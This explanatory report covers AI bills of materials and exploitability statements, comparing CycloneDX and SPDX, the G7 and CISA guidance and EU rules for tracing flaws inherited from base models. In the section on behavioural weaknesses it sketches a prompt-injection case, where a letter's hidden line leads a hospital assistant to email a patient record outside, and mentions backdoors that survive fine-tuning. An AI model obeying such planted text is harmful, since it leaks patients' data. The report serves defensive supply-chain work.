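# AI bills of materials and exploitability statements: tracing inherited model flaws to deployments

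## What problem do these documents address?

An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a piece of software and how they depend on one another. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner bodies, describes an SBOM as a nested list of ingredients, in which components may have subcomponents, and those may have their own. An exploitability statement, or VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, is a machine-readable claim, usually from a supplier, about whether a named vulnerability affects a named product.

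Organisations build software largely from parts that other people wrote. When someone finds a flaw in one of those parts, every organisation downstream has to work out whether it has the part and, if so, whether the flaw can do any harm in the way it uses the part. An SBOM helps answer the first question and a VEX statement the second. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation from December 2027, when the Act's main duties start to apply.

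AI systems have the same problem and also contain a new kind of part, the model. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training produces, and developers routinely build new models from old ones. A deployer, the organisation that runs an AI system for its users or staff, may therefore inherit a weakness from a model it has never heard of.

### Log4j, December 2021

Log4j, a free Java library that records what a program is doing, is the standard example of the search problem, and it predates the current wave of AI. Developers had put it into thousands of other packages, many of which went into further products, so an organisation could run Log4j for years without having chosen it.

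The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a panel of US officials and industry experts, traces the flaw to a feature the project accepted in July 2013. The feature let a log message trigger a look-up on another server. When it was enabled, anyone who could get text of their choosing into the log could make the program fetch and run their code.

An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported this privately on 24 November 2021. Word of it reached social media on 9 December, and the next day the Apache Software Foundation, which supports the project, released a repaired version, 2.15.0, and published the identifier CVE-2021-44228. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public system that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier so that people can match the same flaw across vendor notices, scanner results and government warnings. Authorised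 bodies assign the identifiers, including Apache for its own projects.

A fix was available within a day, but finding the places that needed it took far longer, because nobody had a list of Log4j's users or of the products that contained it. One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on the response. On 13 December CISA began compiling a list of vulnerable products in a public repository, to which researchers and vendors contributed. Three more flaws in Log4j 2 came to light before the end of the month, leading to three more releases (2.16.0, 2.17.0 and 2.17.1), so a team that had found and updated every copy on 10 December soon had to update them again.

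Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the software-industry group SAFECode, counts Log4j among the events that set off the push for software transparency. The episode is a reason to want SBOMs, but it doesn't show that they work. *Cyber Safety Review Board report proposes additional work to make 'SBOM' functional*, by the trade journalist Sara Friedman (2022), quotes the board's finding that it spoke with groups representing organisations that used SBOMs, and none reported having used them to find vulnerable deployments. The board recommended better tools. CISA now says the tools have advanced far beyond those of 2021, which is plausible but doesn't show that they have made any response faster.

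### From a disclosed flaw to a decision

Suppose a deployer runs a product that contains version 2.14.1 of Log4j's core library. With the documents in place, the matching procedure goes like this:

1. Someone discloses the flaw in a public record that names the component and the versions with the defect. For CVE-2021-44228 the defect entered in 2.0-beta9, and 2.15.0 was the first repaired release of the main line.
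2. The deployer searches its SBOMs for the component. Names make poor search keys, since people abbreviate and reuse them, so an SBOM also carries identifiers such as a PURL (Package URL), a standard string that names a package and its version. Here it would be `pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1`, which gives the package registry, the publisher, the name and the release. A program can compare that string with the disclosed range and nobody has to read anything.
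3. If the component is there, the deployer looks for a VEX statement from the product's supplier. The vulnerable code may be present and still be harmless, for instance because the product leaves the dangerous setting off. The supplier is often the only party that knows.
4. The deployer upgrades, shields the system in some other way, or leaves it alone.

The last step, upgrading, can break things, and the review board treated it as a risk decision in its own right. Teams that could not upgrade Log4j right away instead deleted the file that held the vulnerable code, filtered outgoing network traffic, or took machines off the network until they could upgrade.

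Much of the value of searching an SBOM comes from ruling out vulnerabilities. CISA expects that recipients of an SBOM should be able to conclude that a new vulnerability does not affect them if the component is not on the list. That inference holds only if the list is complete, including the components of components, and the disclosure and the list use matching identifiers. CISA argues that a VEX statement avoids unnecessary effort where "a trusted source" judges that a potential risk is not an actual one, so the deployer has to decide whom to trust.

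For an ordinary library, these conditions are hard to meet but familiar. The flaw has a public identifier, the component has a PURL, and the release number shows which copies are defective and which are repaired.

### What a model adds to the list

Ngo counts training datasets, pre-trained weights, and the libraries and frameworks used to build and run models as parts of the AI supply chain, and points out that an ordinary SBOM may contain nothing about the weights or the data. The AI-BOM is meant to fill that gap. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a voluntary set of minimum elements. They include a model's name, identifier and version, a hash of its weights (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes), and its lineage, the record of which models and datasets it came from. ANSSI, in *Software bill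 of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), expects these elements to change with the technology. The G7 agencies use the term "SBOM for AI", while CycloneDX, one of the two main SBOM formats alongside SPDX, calls its own version an ML-BOM.

Lineage matters because a model can pass through several organisations before it is deployed. A developer trains a base model and publishes its weights. Another company fine-tunes it, training it further on its own data. Somebody else quantises the result, storing the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Fine-tuning and quantisation each produce a derived model, as do merging several models and distillation, which trains a new model on another's outputs. A deployer then loads the final file into an inference engine, the program that runs the model and answers requests.

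A library normally passes through such a chain unchanged. Log4j 2.14.1, for example, is usually the same file with the same version number in every product that ships it. Fine-tuning a model changes many or all of its weights and produces a file with a new name and hash, so a search for the base model's hash will not find the fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned model can be traced to its base only through a lineage entry that somebody chose to write.

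Guidance differs on how to describe relationships between components. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group provides for two relationships, in which one component includes another or is largely derived from it. CISA's baseline for all software, published two months later, defines a dependency as a component that another needs to operate. That definition fits a library but not an ancestor model, because a quantised model can run without the original.

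In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) call lineage critical for tracing newly identified risks and inherited characteristics. They acknowledge that lineage is hard to document after extensive retraining or merging, and that many of the largest commercial suppliers treat it as a trade secret. They recommend keeping the lineage field and openly recording the gap as a known unknown. They also say that an AI-BOM can show what went into a system but cannot fully capture how the system behaves at a given moment, a limit that bears directly on model flaws.

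### Two deployments

Two invented deployments show where these difficulties arise. Both belong to the same hospital, and staff use both for the same job.

Deployment A is a document assistant that the hospital runs on its own servers. Staff ask questions, retrieval software finds relevant letters and protocols in the hospital's files, and a model writes answers from them. The assistant's only tool sends email. The model began as an open-weight base model, whose weights anyone may download. One company fine-tuned it on medical text, and a third party quantised that version and uploaded it to a public repository, where the hospital found it. An open-source inference engine serves the model.

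Deployment B has the same documents, retrieval software and email tool, but sends each question and the retrieved text to a model hosted by a provider. The hospital never holds the model's weights, so it has no model file to inspect and no inference engine to maintain.

A complete AI-BOM for A would list the quantised model and its two ancestors, the datasets used to build them, the engine and all the packages it depends on, the retrieval software and the email tool. For B, the hospital can list its own code and the library that calls the provider, but it may know nothing about the model except its name and provider. Ngo expects that an AI-BOM for a closed model may offer little beyond a vendor name, a version and a file hash. The hospital does not have the model file, so it cannot supply even the hash. CISA asks SBOM authors in that position to mark the value as unknown.

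The two also differ in who could issue a VEX statement about the model. B's provider knows a good deal about its model but might not share that information. In A, the person who uploaded the quantised file may not know how the hospital uses it and probably has no obligation to the hospital.

### Four kinds of inherited flaw

The matching procedure depends on what a disclosure can identify, which varies widely for flaws that reach a hospital like this one through its suppliers.

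| Inherited flaw | Can it name a component? | Can it name a version? | Can it name a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code flaw in a framework | Yes, a software package | Yes, a range of releases | Normally, a repaired release |
| Tampered or malicious model file | Yes, a particular file | The file's hash does the job | Removal, or a clean copy if one exists |
| Behavioural weakness in the weights | Yes, a model, though often many share the weakness | Seldom one that separates weak copies from sound ones | Normally not, only safeguards around the model |
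| Weakness in a hosted model | Yes, a provider's model | Only if the provider offers fixed versions | Sometimes, on the provider's side |

A code flaw in a framework is a vulnerability in the software that loads, serves or connects a model. If a crafted request could make the inference engine in Deployment A run an attacker's code, the hospital would face the same kind of problem as Log4j in a different library, and the same tools should apply. It would want to learn from a VEX statement whether its own configuration exposes the bug, which depends on whether it has enabled the defective feature and whether outsiders can reach the server. Deployment B can also have framework flaws, since its retrieval software and client library are code too.

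A tampered or malicious model file is one that somebody has altered or planted. Some file formats for weights, of which Python's pickle is the best known, can carry instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file. Ngo lists the impersonation of model publishers among the documented threats, and Deployment A is exposed to it because the hospital took its copy from a third party. Once someone has identified a bad file, its hash can be used to recognize exact copies. But an attacker can change one byte and upload the file again with a new hash. The hospital can use a hash recorded on the day of the download to check whether the file has changed since then, but not whether it was already bad.

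A behavioural weakness in the weights lies in how the model responds, and the code and the file may both be sound. The most familiar example is susceptibility to prompt injection, where a model mistakes text in its input for an instruction. Somebody sends the hospital a letter with a hidden line telling the assistant to email the patient's record to an outside address. The retrieval software picks up the letter, the model follows the line, and the email tool sends the record. Another example is a backdoor, a response that someone has trained into the model to appear only on a certain trigger. If a backdoor arrives in a tampered file, the hash identifies that file, but a model later fine-tuned from it has a different hash and may still have the backdoor. Such weaknesses have no equivalent of 2.15.0, because they are mostly a matter of degree rather than one faulty line.

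A weakness in a hosted model may be of the same behavioural sort or may lie in the provider's own software, and the hospital cannot examine it in either case. The provider may improve or worsen the model without changing its name, and the hospital's list would stay the same. CISA acknowledges that frequent changes and shared responsibility complicate the use of SBOMs for any software that runs as a service. The hospital still controls what surrounds the model. If the letter with the hidden line works in Deployment B, it works through the hospital's own email tool, which the hospital can restrict or remove without waiting for the provider.

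## How do CycloneDX and SPDX describe a model?

CycloneDX and SPDX can both describe a model and identify the model it came from, but neither requires anyone to record that origin. A fair test of the formats is whether the hospital could find its document assistant by searching its files after someone discloses a flaw in the base model behind Deployment A.

### The CycloneDX ML-BOM

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. It added support for describing models in version 1.5, in June 2023. Ecma International also publishes version 1.7 as a formal standard, ECMA-424, dated December 2025, which covers machine learning models as well as software, hardware and services. Ecma notes that the standard has no mechanism for verifying that a file is accurate or complete, so a file can conform and still be wrong about where a model came from.

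An ML-BOM is an ordinary CycloneDX file in which at least one component is a model. Every component has a type, such as `library` or `application`, and a model's type is `machine-learning-model`. A valid entry needs only a type and a name, and the fields described below are optional.

The `purl` and `hashes` fields identify the model. The PURL standard has a form for Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. It gives the owner's name, the model's name and, after an @ sign, the commit, which identifies one saved state of the model's folder. The `hashes` field holds fingerprints of the file. Large models often come as several weight files, so the BOM's author has to list each file separately or decide which one to hash. The PURL can change even when the weights do not, either because somebody uploads an exact copy under another account or because the owner edits the model's description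 page, which creates a new commit. The hashes of the weight files stay the same in both cases.

The `modelCard` object holds, in structured form, the information developers usually publish in a model card, a document that describes a model to potential users. Its `modelParameters` part covers the task, the architecture, the inputs and outputs, and the datasets. Its `quantitativeAnalysis` part holds test results. CycloneDX's published example gives a text-to-speech model's word error rate as 3.2%, with a confidence interval from 3.0% to 3.5%. The `considerations` part can describe intended users, technical limitations and ethical risks, mostly in sentences. A developer could mention susceptibility to prompt injection there as a technical limitation, but a program could not match that text to a disclosure.

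Datasets can also be components, of type `data`. The model card refers to them by `bom-ref`, a label unique within the file, so a search that starts from a dataset can find every model in the file that used it. The dataset in the published example has the version "SNAPSHOT" and a web address. If the content at that address later changed, readers could not tell from these details what the developer trained on.

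The `dependencies` list records which components need which others. CycloneDX also lets an author label parts of the inventory as complete, incomplete or unknown. Version 1.7 supports citations, which record who contributed a piece of information and when. That could help with tracing lineage, since a claim about a model's origin is more credible coming from the company that fine-tuned it than from a stranger who re-uploaded it.

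CycloneDX records the base model in `pedigree.ancestors`, a field for the components from which the current one derives. The field is older than CycloneDX's support for models and is usually used to document forks, which are separately developed copies of software projects. Each ancestor is itself a component entry, so it can have its own PURL, hashes and ancestors.

Changes made to the model along the way are harder to record. CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* reserves names for optional notes on a model, including names for the fine-tuning method and the precision of the weights. Its table spells the first `tune_method`, but its example spells it `tuning_method`, so a search for either spelling will probably miss some files. The listed keywords cover several ways of fine-tuning but not merging or distillation, although authors may use similar keywords of their own.

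### Deployment A as a file

Here is a short ML-BOM for the hospital's self-hosted assistant. The names are invented and the hashes cut short.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "bom-ref": "assistant",
      "type": "application",
      "name": "document-assistant"
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "bom-ref": "model",
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
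      "name": "medical-8b-q4",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-uploader/medical-8b-q4@c41e",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "3b7e" }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "medical-8b",
            "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-health/medical-8b@90d2",
            "pedigree": {
              "ancestors": [
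                {
                  "type": "machine-learning-model",
                  "name": "base-8b",
                  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-8b@7fa8"
                }
              ]
            }
          }
        ]
      }
    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "engine",
      "type": "application",
      "name": "example-engine",
      "version": "0.9.2",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/example-engine@0.9.2"
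    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "assistant", "dependsOn": ["engine", "model"] }
  ]
}
```

The hospital runs the quantised model, `medical-8b-q4`. Its pedigree contains the fine-tuned model, whose own pedigree contains the base model, `base-8b`. Neither ancestor appears in the main component list or in `dependencies`, because the assistant doesn't need them to run. A scanner that reads only the main list, which is enough for ordinary libraries, would find the engine and the quantised model but miss `base-8b`.

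The search therefore has to look inside the pedigrees. Suppose the hospital keeps one such file per product in a folder called `boms`. With jq, a common command-line tool for filtering JSON, this finds every product that descends from the base model:

```
jq -r --arg base "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-8b" '
  select(any(.. | objects | .pedigree.ancestors[]?.purl // empty;
             split("@")[0] == $base))
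  | .metadata.component.name
' boms/*.json
```

The two dots make jq visit every object at any depth, so it reaches ancestors of ancestors. It removes the commit from each ancestor's PURL, if there is one, and compares the rest with the base model's PURL, so any revision matches. For the file above, it prints `document-assistant`. A product that runs `base-8b` unchanged has no ancestor to match, so finding it takes a second search over the main component list.

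The query's result depends on how the author filled in the file. In CycloneDX's published example, the ancestor has a name, a version and links to two further files, but no PURL and no hash, so the query would miss it. A more thorough program could follow the links, which lead to the base model's own CycloneDX file and a file on how its developer made it. The same problem arises if whoever quantised the hospital's model lists only `medical-8b` as its ancestor. The hospital has to find a file for `medical-8b`, which may not exist.

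Distillation is a less obvious gap because a distilled model may share none of its teacher's weights. One author might list the teacher as an ancestor, while another might list the teacher's outputs as a dataset. A search through ancestors would find the teacher only in the first case.

Deployment B calls its model over a network. CycloneDX has a separate list for services, which records the address a product calls, how it authenticates and what data flows each way. A service entry has no pedigree field, so to record what the provider's model came from, the hospital has to list the model as a component too, with most fields blank.

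### SPDX and its AI profile

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, began as a way to exchange licence information. Version 3.0, released in April 2024, divided the format into profiles, which are parts of the standard that a file can claim to satisfy. Only the Core profile is mandatory, so the AI and Dataset profiles are optional.

SPDX describes a model as a package of class `AIPackage`. ND-CRANE's developers' guide, *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, explains that this is a specialised kind of software package, so a model can have a version, download location, PURL and hashes, just as a library can. The AI profile adds fields for the model's type, training, test metrics, known limitations, safety risks and energy use. Some of these fields hold free text and others hold name-value pairs. One SPDX example records an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of about 0.47. The Dataset profile covers details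 such as a dataset's size, how it was collected and cleaned, its known biases and whether it contains sensitive personal information.

SPDX's AI profile has a field for the energy used in fine-tuning but none for the model that was fine-tuned. SPDX records that link, like most others, through a relationship, a separate record with a type, a starting point and one or more targets. The `trainedOn` type links a model to its training data, `testedOn` links it to its test data, and `descendantOf`, which goes back to SPDX 2, links it to its ancestors. SPDX's *Individual* entry for the older relationship defines a descendant as something of the same lineage but with a later date, which describes a fine-tuned model well, and gives a modified file as the example.

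The first step of Deployment A's lineage looks like this, with the record's own identifier and creation details left out:

```json
{
  "type": "Relationship",
  "relationshipType": "descendantOf",
  "from": "https://example.org/medical-8b-q4",
  "to": ["https://example.org/medical-8b"]
}
```

A second record links `medical-8b` to `base-8b`. To find a base model's descendants, a program collects everything with a `descendantOf` link to it, then repeats this for each result until it finds nothing new. It also has to read the reverse type, `ancestorOf`, because authors may write the link from either end.

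The tracing program then has to find the products that contain the affected models. An author can link a model to software with `hasDataFile`, and SPDX gives an AI model file as an example of a data file. However, SPDX defines this relationship as not implying dependency. A tool that follows only `dependsOn` links, as it might for libraries, would miss the model's link to the software.

The AI profile requires none of this. SPDX's *AI* page gives two conformance rules. Each model must have exactly one declared licence and exactly one concluded licence, which is the licence the SPDX file's author decided applies. A file that leaves out the base model can satisfy both rules.

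### How the AI extension came about

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group wrote the two profiles. The group formed in 2021 and held weekly calls open to anyone. By May 2024 it had met 82 times, with 92 participants, 20 of whom attended more than six meetings. Members considered 103 candidate fields, many of them from model cards and similar documents. They kept a field only if it was relevant, they had a way to represent it, and the group agreed it was necessary. The paper reports 36 new fields, although its counts for the two profiles, 20 and 18, add up to 38. Eleven of the new fields are required. A public consultation that began in May 2023 produced 20 proposed changes to the AI parts, and the group accepted 16.

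The group chose to make the profiles easy to adopt first and left more ambitious fields for later releases. That seems reasonable for a new standard, and it helps explain why so few fields are mandatory.

Rajbahadur and colleagues then checked whether the fields could hold the information that various people want. The fields could represent 13 of 14 items from the EU AI Act's registration rules, and all 46 requirements from eight studies of compliance, open-source risk and supply chains. A team at a large software company found that the fields covered everything in its internal ethics and legal checklists. Some of the standard's developers also did the mapping. Two outside groups, of 12 and four people, judged the method used for the 46 requirements sound but said that a line-by-line review would take more time.

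These checks are good evidence that SPDX has somewhere to put most of what regulators and lawyers ask for, but none of them starts with a flaw in a base model and tries to find the affected products. The ten practitioners interviewed for the paper asked for the lineage of data. They also wanted to know things about models such as their behaviour, parameters, biases and licences, but the paper's summary of their requests doesn't list the base model. The interviews took place between 2022 and mid-2023, when fewer companies were building on other people's open-weight language models, which may explain the omission.

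They also asked for configuration and deployment fields, which the group postponed to version 3.1. SPDX (2026) published the first release candidate of 3.1 for testing in January 2026 and warned that features might change or disappear before the final version. According to Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, the candidate raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76 and adds profiles for services and hardware, among others. Bennet co-chairs the group that maintains the AI and Dataset profiles.

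A buyer should also check which version of SPDX a contract refers to. The Object Management Group, an industry standards consortium, adopted version 3.0 in *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX)* (2025). The published international standard, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, is older than the AI profiles. ISO/IEC has a draft revision based on SPDX 3, but CISA was still citing the 2021 edition in July 2026. If a contract names only the 2021 edition, a supplier could meet it with a file that has no AI fields.

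### The two formats on this one task

| For tracing a base model | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ancestor goes | Inside the derived model's entry | In a package of its own, with a link |
| Several generations | Nested entries, or a link to another file | One link per generation |
| A merge of several models | Several ancestors in one list | Several targets of one link |
| How the model changed | Optional notes, with no keyword for merging or distillation | Free text about training |
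| "This model has no ancestor" | No dedicated value | A link to a built-in "none" element |
| Must the author record it? | No | No |

If a CycloneDX entry for a model has no pedigree, the reader can't tell whether the developer trained the model from scratch or the entry's author left out the ancestor. CycloneDX's completeness labels cover components, services and dependencies, but not pedigrees. An SPDX author can state that a model has no ancestor, or that they make no claim either way.

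SPDX therefore records more for this task. CycloneDX is easier to search, since a short command can search a folder of files, whereas an SPDX search has to assemble the links before following them. SPDX's approach is more useful to an organisation with hundreds of products, because many products can point to one shared entry for a base model, provided they all use the same identifier for it. For a hospital with a few dozen files, the difference is small. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format, so the hospital will probably receive both. It could combine them into one table listing each product with the PURLs of its ancestors.

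### What the guidance asks for

The formats determine what a supplier can record, but what it should record depends on laws, contracts and official guidance. Two official texts from 2026 address this directly.

The first is the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's set of minimum elements for AI, dated 12 May 2026. It has 50 voluntary elements in seven clusters, which the group describes as an addition to the general minimum elements for any SBOM. The set builds on the concept in the group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, credits its Italian and German counterparts, ACN and BSI, with negotiating the new text.

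| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The file itself: author, signature, tool, date, and how components relate |
| System level properties | 9 | The AI system as a whole, including its components and data flows |
| Models | 13 | Name, identifier, version, producer, description, hash, training, licence and more |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Identity, origin, content, sensitivity and licence of the data |
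| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, security policy, vulnerability referencing |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operational performance |

Lineage falls under the "Model description" element, together with the model's capabilities and known limitations. The examples there mention the predecessor used for fine-tuning or distillation, but the working group doesn't ask for its identifier or hash. The Models cluster is for models that the system uses, and Deployment A doesn't use `base-8b`, so the base model gets no entry with those fields there either. A supplier could satisfy the "Model description" element by writing "quantised version of Medical 8B, a fine-tune of Base 8B". A person would understand this, but a search for the PURL would find nothing, and a search for "base-8b"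 would miss it because of the space.

The last security element, "Vulnerability referencing", links to databases that give the exploitability of known vulnerabilities in the model or system, so users can decide whether to deploy it in a given context. In the example, this is a fixed link to the provider's security repository. The hospital can use it to find the repository, but would need a VEX statement for the status of a particular flaw.

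The second text is the general 2026 SBOM Minimum Elements, which CISA and its partners published on 29 July. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* confirms that the 2026 text replaces the 2021 US text. The new text covers all software, including AI, but adds no AI-specific elements. CISA refers readers to the G7 text for those.

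### Tracing the base model under each text

Suppose researchers report a backdoor in `base-8b`, and the hospital wants to know whether Deployment A descends from it.

If the assistant's SBOM follows only CISA's baseline, the model may be missing. CISA allows an SBOM to exclude non-code files and doesn't say whether weights count as code. A weights file in a format that stores only numbers contains no instructions, so a supplier could reasonably leave it out. CISA also defines a component's hash as that of an "executable component artifact", which fits a program better than a set of weights. But it names AI systems as possible components. Two careful suppliers could read this differently, so the hospital's SBOM might or might not list the quantised model.

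Even a list that includes the quantised model has no natural place for the base model, which is not a dependency in CISA's sense. The hospital's search therefore finds nothing. If the hospital followed CISA's expectation that an unlisted component means an unaffected product, it would clear a product derived from the flawed model.

CISA asks SBOM authors to say when information is missing and whether it is unknown or withheld. This rule would help with models whose makers treat lineage as a trade secret, but it covers only information that the listed data fields require. Lineage is not one of those fields, so a supplier can omit it without saying so.

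CISA has addressed a similar problem in ordinary code, where a developer copies functions from another project. It suggests that the SBOM author list the copied code as though it were a local copy of the project and treat it as included. An SBOM author could extend that advice to borrowed weights by listing `base-8b` as part of the fine-tuned model. The search would then work, but the list would contain a component that is not there, and scanners would report every flaw in the base model against the product, whether or not the flaw survived fine-tuning.

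The G7 text goes further, since its "SBOM dependency relationship" element also counts a component that is "largely derived from" another. The stated purpose is to document forks and backports, which are fixes copied into older releases, but the definition seems to cover models too, because the working group describes AI systems as software and calls a model a software component. If the hospital's supplier records `medical-8b-q4` as derived from `medical-8b`, and `medical-8b` as derived from `base-8b`, these structured links correspond to `pedigree.ancestors` in CycloneDX and `descendantOf` in SPDX, and the searches described above will find them.

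The word "largely" is open to some interpretation. A quantised model clearly qualifies, but a model merged from four others in equal parts is not largely derived from any one of them, and a distilled model may share no weights with its teacher. The "Model description" element mentions distillation, but only as part of the description.

The G7 text allows another, cruder way to trace the model. Its "Model producer" element accepts several names, including companies that took part in pre-training or fine-tuning, so the quantised model's entry could name the developer of `base-8b`. CISA, by contrast, asks for exactly one producer per component. A search for the developer's name would return every product built on any of its models, which is too many, but it would give the hospital a first list to check by hand.

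A supplier can follow both texts at once, but it can also describe the lineage in a sentence, or leave it out, and still claim to follow the general baseline. The hospital can prevent this in its contracts by asking for the derivation relationship, with a PURL for every ancestor and an explicit "unknown" where the supplier's knowledge ends.

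## Do deployers receive complete and reliable lists?

Deployers usually have no legal right to a bill of materials. EU law requires manufacturers to write SBOMs, but mainly so that regulators can see them. It also exempts many makers of open models from documenting their models for the companies that build on them. US law requires less. A deployer can generate an AI-BOM from a model's public page, but the result depends on what the publisher wrote there and what the tool can read.

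### Who must supply what

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets the clearest SBOM duty, which starts on 11 December 2027. The SBOM must be in a common machine-readable format and cover at least the top-level dependencies, the components the product uses directly. It can therefore leave out the components inside those components, which is how Log4j often entered products.

A manufacturer must show the SBOM to a market surveillance authority that gives a reason for asking. It doesn't have to share the SBOM with customers, but if it chooses to, it must tell them where to find it. A hospital that buys a finished document assistant would therefore have to negotiate for the list.

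The Act's rules on handling vulnerabilities may help deployers more. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a third-party component must report it to the component's maintainer and deal with the flaw in its own product throughout the support period. Under the Act's timetable, from 11 September 2026 it must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities and inform affected users.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to give documentation to companies that intend to build the models into their own AI systems. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, licence, input and output formats, and the type and provenance of its training data. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then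 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Annex XII doesn't require providers to name a base model, and the documentation doesn't have to be machine-readable.

Article 53 exempts a provider from this duty if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage. The exemption doesn't cover models the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones.

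For Deployment A, the hospital's self-hosted assistant, the developer of `base-8b` owes no Annex XII documentation if the model's licence qualifies for the exemption. The company that fine-tuned the model on medical text probably doesn't count as a provider, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally reserve that status for modifications that use more than a third of the original model's training compute. The person who quantised the result used almost no training compute, so the same probably applies to them. It's quite possible that nobody in the chain owes the hospital anything under Article 53.

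The hospital has a stronger legal claim to documentation for Deployment B, which calls a hosted model that the hospital can't inspect. If the hospital built that assistant itself, the model's provider probably owes it the Annex XII documentation. If the hospital bought the assistant, the provider owes the documentation to the vendor.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, issued a memorandum in 2022 telling agencies to obtain a signed statement from software suppliers that they followed secure development practices. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM. OMB rescinded that memorandum and its 2023 follow-up in January 2026. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs, and may still ask for the statement or require an SBOM in its contracts. A separate law requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to submit an SBOM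 to the Food and Drug Administration, but a document assistant would not normally be a medical device. CISA's minimum elements describe what an SBOM should contain but don't require anyone to provide one.

For most deployers, then, whether they receive a complete and reliable list depends on the contract. Contracts work best when the buyer can check the requirements, and only some of the G7's minimum elements for AI are easy to check. Allan Friedman, co-author of the Institute for Security and Technology memo, has criticised many of the G7 clusters as hard to measure or define. A buyer can compare a hash with a file in seconds, but a clause that asks for "operational performance" doesn't specify which measure the supplier should use or under what conditions.

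### What a deployer can generate for itself

A hospital that receives no list can make one from the model's page on Hugging Face. OWASP offers a free generator that takes a model's name, reads its public page and files, and writes a CycloneDX file. It also scores the file for completeness, which is meant to show how well the publisher documented the model. In an undated copy of the generator's web page, the counter of AI-BOMs produced stood at 3,085. That is small compared with the nearly three million models on Hugging Face, although the counter may miss people who run the tool on their own machines.

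Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran the largest test of this approach in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They took a snapshot of 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran the OWASP generator on each. About 84% of those were text-generation models. The sample contains no supplier-written AI-BOMs, so the results show only how much one tool can extract from public pages, not what suppliers send to customers.

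The mean score was 54.31 out of 100 and the median 54.10. The lowest file scored 46.60 and the highest 68.70. The formula behind the score is:

`score = P × (20R + 20M + 20B + 30D + 10E)`

Each letter in the brackets is the share of one category's fields that are present: required fields (R), metadata (M), basic facts about the model (B), model-card documentation (D) and external references (E). P is a penalty of 10% if two or three critical fields are missing and 20% if four or more are, plus another 5% if five or more important fields are missing.

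| Category | Weight | Mean coverage | Mean points | Lowest coverage | Lowest points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.0 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 | 71.5% | 14.3 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 | 6% | 1.8 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Total before penalty | 100 | | 57.0 | | 49.1 |

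The points here are calculated from the coverage figures Erfan and colleagues report and the scoring weights. Taking the smallest penalty, 5%, off the mean total gives 54.2, very close to the reported mean, so nearly every file seems to have received that penalty. Taking 5% off the sum of the lowest points in each category gives 46.6, the lowest score in the study. A model whose page says almost nothing therefore scores about 46.6, and the average model scores fewer than eight points more, so an average of 54 out of 100 does not mean that the lists are about half complete. In the model-card category, where a publisher's effort counts most, average coverage is below a fifth.

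### How much of the score comes from the tool

Even the lowest scores are high because many of the points come from fields the generator fills in itself. The four required fields are the format's name and version, a serial number and the file's version. The generator writes all four for every model, so the 100% shows that it produces valid CycloneDX but gives a deployer no information about the publisher.

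Metadata barely varies either. The generator filled in the model's primary purpose and supplier in 99.99% of files, its domain in four files, and its compliance with standards and degree of autonomy in none. Among the basic facts, every file had a name, a type, a version and a PURL, and only the licence varied much, appearing in 73.14% of files. Two of the four external references link back to the model's own page and download location, which gives every file half the marks for external references. The other two are more informative, as 58.70% of files linked to a code repository and 13.50% to a paper.

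The tool also seems to have caused some of the zeros. The fields for intended use, ethical considerations, test metrics and training information were empty in all 97,940 files. It would be surprising if no publisher had covered any of these topics, and evidence from another generator suggests that many had.

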